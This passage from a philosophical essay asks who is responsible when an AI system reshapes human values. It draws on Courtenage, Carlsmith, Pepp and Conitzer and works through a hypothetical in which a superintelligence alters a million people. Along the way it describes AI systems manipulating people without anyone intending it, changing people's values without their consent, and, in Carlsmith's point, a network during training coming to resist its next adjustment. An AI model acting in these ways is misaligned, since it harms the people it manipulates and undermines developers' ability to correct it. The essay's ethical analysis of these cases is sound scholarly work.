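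Courtenage argues that adding randomness would not let a machine escape its design, because the design would still require it to follow the random result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not help either, because it would judge each revision by standards that came from the original design. But he concedes that a very general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot whose makers tell it to make people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn how. He does not say how general a design has to be, and he leaves open who is responsible for the harm a machine does if the machine itself is not.

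His comparison works best when the machine does what its designers wanted. If a company built a system to make people callous, the system would be carrying out the company's plan. The comparison works less well if a system made people callous and no controller had intended that result.

The machine may also be more like Ernie than like someone whose mind has been tampered with, because it had no earlier values for its designers to override. Fischer and Carlsmith both think an agent designed this way can still be responsible. However, Carlsmith notes that developers repeatedly adjust an existing network during training, and at some stage it might have values of its own and not want the next adjustment. If so, the finished system would be more like Sally, whose values psychologists replaced overnight, and it would have a better excuse.

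Courtenage's principle could also excuse humans. If an AI is excused because it was designed for someone else's purposes, it is hard to see why a human whom the AI had designed before birth would not be excused too.

### Manipulation without a guilty manipulator

Courtenage may be right, or the system may lack something else that responsibility requires, such as the ability to understand guilt. People who excuse anyone whose reasoning was bypassed can still excuse those the system rewrites, because they would also excuse someone changed by a storm. But even if the system isn't responsible, it may still differ from a storm.

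In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp and colleagues argue that an algorithm can manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. Their example is an Instagram algorithm that shows people extreme right-wing videos partly because the videos get them to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. They contrast this with a stranger whose appearance makes a man called Daniel want to go drinking. The stranger is not manipulating Daniel, because the effect on him is not why the stranger looks that way.

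By this test, a system that chose its words because they changed people would be manipulating them. A storm that altered someone's values would not be manipulating her, because neither an aim of changing her nor the past success of such changes caused it. Manipulation in this sense does not require blame. Some orchids resemble female wasps because the resemblance attracts males, which then carry the pollen. These orchids trick the wasps, but nobody blames the orchids. A superintelligence without moral agency could likewise manipulate all of humanity without being to blame.

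A superintelligence would not always be just a tool either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes people who use AI to manipulate others from AI systems that manipulate people while pursuing narrow objectives. Developers who order a system to corrupt people are using a tool, and we can blame them as we would blame someone who used a drug to do it. But if they tell the system to reduce loneliness, and it does this by making people care less about their friends, it has done something its developers never asked for.

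### From the developers to the system to the people

If the developers intended the reshaping and the wrong that followed, having a machine between them and the victim does little to change their responsibility. Stringer would be no less to blame if he had used a machine to work out what to tell Omar. If the developers foresaw both but intended neither, they need a serious reason for going ahead, as a chatbot company would.

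The developers cannot escape blame just by saying that the machine made the decision. If the machine is not an agent, there is no other wrongdoer whose free act could break the chain of responsibility. If it is an agent, Blomberg's argument still allows both it and the developers to be fully to blame. And if it is an agent but its design excuses it, as Courtenage thinks, it is a poor candidate to take the blame in their place.

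Developers' responsibility is harder to judge when they did not foresee the reshaping at all. Conitzer gives an extreme case in his second memoir. Ants have somehow made humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. The humans then breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ant colonies for the pleasure of killing them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what a farm is.

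Conitzer writes about how to direct superintelligent machines, not blame. But the ants seem to have a perfect excuse for not foreseeing the farms. Developers whose system changed human values in an equally unimaginable way would have much the same excuse for the *particular* change, and for the assaults or betrayals that followed from it.

Developers who have read Conitzer, or anyone else who gives the same warning, would have less excuse for building the system than the ants had, because unlike the ants they know that they are creating something that might act in ways they could never understand. They are therefore open to the charge of recklessness that Curley brings against the open theist's God. How much they are to blame depends on what they hoped to gain, what precautions they took, and whether the people they put at risk had any say.

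The developers could reply that their system was not nearly that far beyond them. Conitzer suggests that many researchers have more modest machines in mind. But if the developers could understand what such a machine was doing, they could probably have foreseen more of its effects or found them by testing. Either way, once they discover that the system is changing people, they can no longer plead ignorance, and if they leave it running, they are knowingly allowing the change.

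### A change to a million people

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence makes a million adults less resentful and less timid, and the assaults they commit fall from 1,000 a year to 600. Suppose also that nobody commits more than one assault a year. Of the 600 assaults, 50 are by people who would otherwise have harmed no one because they were too frightened to act on their anger. The other 550 are by people who would have attacked someone anyway, so the fall of 400 is 450 assaults prevented minus 50 added.

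| Assaults | Number | The people who commit them or hold back | The system, if it is a moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have happened, but do not | 450 | Credit if good arguments changed them, little at first if it rewrote them overnight | Credit, if it acted out of concern for the victims |
| Would have happened anyway | 550 | To blame much as before | At most, to blame for not preventing them |
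| Happen only because of the change | 50 | To blame if good arguments changed them, largely excused if it replaced their values | To blame, unless it had a good enough reason and no better way |

Whether the 50 new attackers are to blame also depends on how much the system changed them. Someone who became slightly bolder, and could easily have walked away, is still to blame even if the system bypassed his judgement. He is more like the man with a subliminal urge to eat a snack than like Sally. But the system should also be held responsible for making him bolder.

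If the system could predict which 50 people would become violent, it could have left them out, and it would need to explain why it did not. If it could predict only the number, it would be more like a doctor who vaccinates a million people knowing that a few will react badly. But people usually agree to a vaccine and bear most of the risk themselves. The victims of the 50 did not agree to the change, and knowing that it spared 450 strangers does not comfort them.

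The other 550 assaults would have happened without the change, so the people who commit them cannot blame it. The system is like a bystander who tried to prevent 1,000 assaults and stopped only 450. If the system could easily have stopped more, it needs an excuse for not doing so. It would also bear more responsibility if the change made any of the 550 worse, for example if a man who would have shoved someone stabbed them instead.

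It is misleading to ask who deserves credit for the net fall of 400, because that figure subtracts the 50 from the 450, and the system's credit for the 450 does not cancel its blame for the 50. Similarly, a surgeon who saves nine patients and carelessly kills a tenth deserves thanks from the nine and blame for the death, rather than just credit for saving eight. If developers ordered the change knowing both figures, they share the credit and the blame. If the fall in violence was an accident, they deserve little credit for it, though they may still be to blame for taking the risk.

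The net figure does matter when deciding whether to make the change at all. Four hundred fewer assaults a year is a strong reason in favour. If the million people had agreed and there was no gentler way to achieve this, the system might be justified and so not to blame for the 50 assaults, though it would still owe the victims help and an explanation. Without the million people's agreement, the change would be much harder to justify. The 50 assaults would be only side effects, but changing people's values without asking them would be the means, and St Paul's rule against doing evil so that good may come would apply to that.

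The system might also be the only one able to tell which assaults were the new ones. Each of the 600 attackers could say that he would never have hurt anyone without the change, and 50 of them would be right. A court would wrongly excuse the other 550 if it believed everyone, or overlook a possible excuse for the 50 if it believed no one.

The example works only for people who already exist. If the system had instead designed a new generation to be less violent, we could not point to 50 attackers who would otherwise have harmed no one, because most of the attackers would never have been born without the design. Carlsmith, citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, notes that most of our influence on future generations is of this kind. The system could still be to blame for the assaults it foresaw, but the attackers could not complain that it had made them worse than they used to be.

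### If the changed people approve

If the system had rewritten the million people overnight, it could also have made them delighted with their new characters and given them the opinion that it had done nothing wrong. Lewis saw a similar difficulty for the conditioners. He thought duty could not guide them in deciding whether people would go on having an idea of duty at all, because duty itself would be in question.

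Carlsmith replies that we can judge a proposed change by what we value now. If someone offered to make us love cruelty instead of joy, we could refuse because we love joy and do not want a cruel world. The power to change our values tomorrow does not take away the ones we have today, just as the power to redefine the word "dog" does not stop us from talking about dogs now.

If he is right, people do not need to wait to hear whether those the system changed approve of the change. Their approval would be worth something if the system had persuaded them openly and let them hear the other side, but it would tell us very little if the system had changed them in their sleep. In that case it would be better to know what they had thought the day before, which the system could have asked them.
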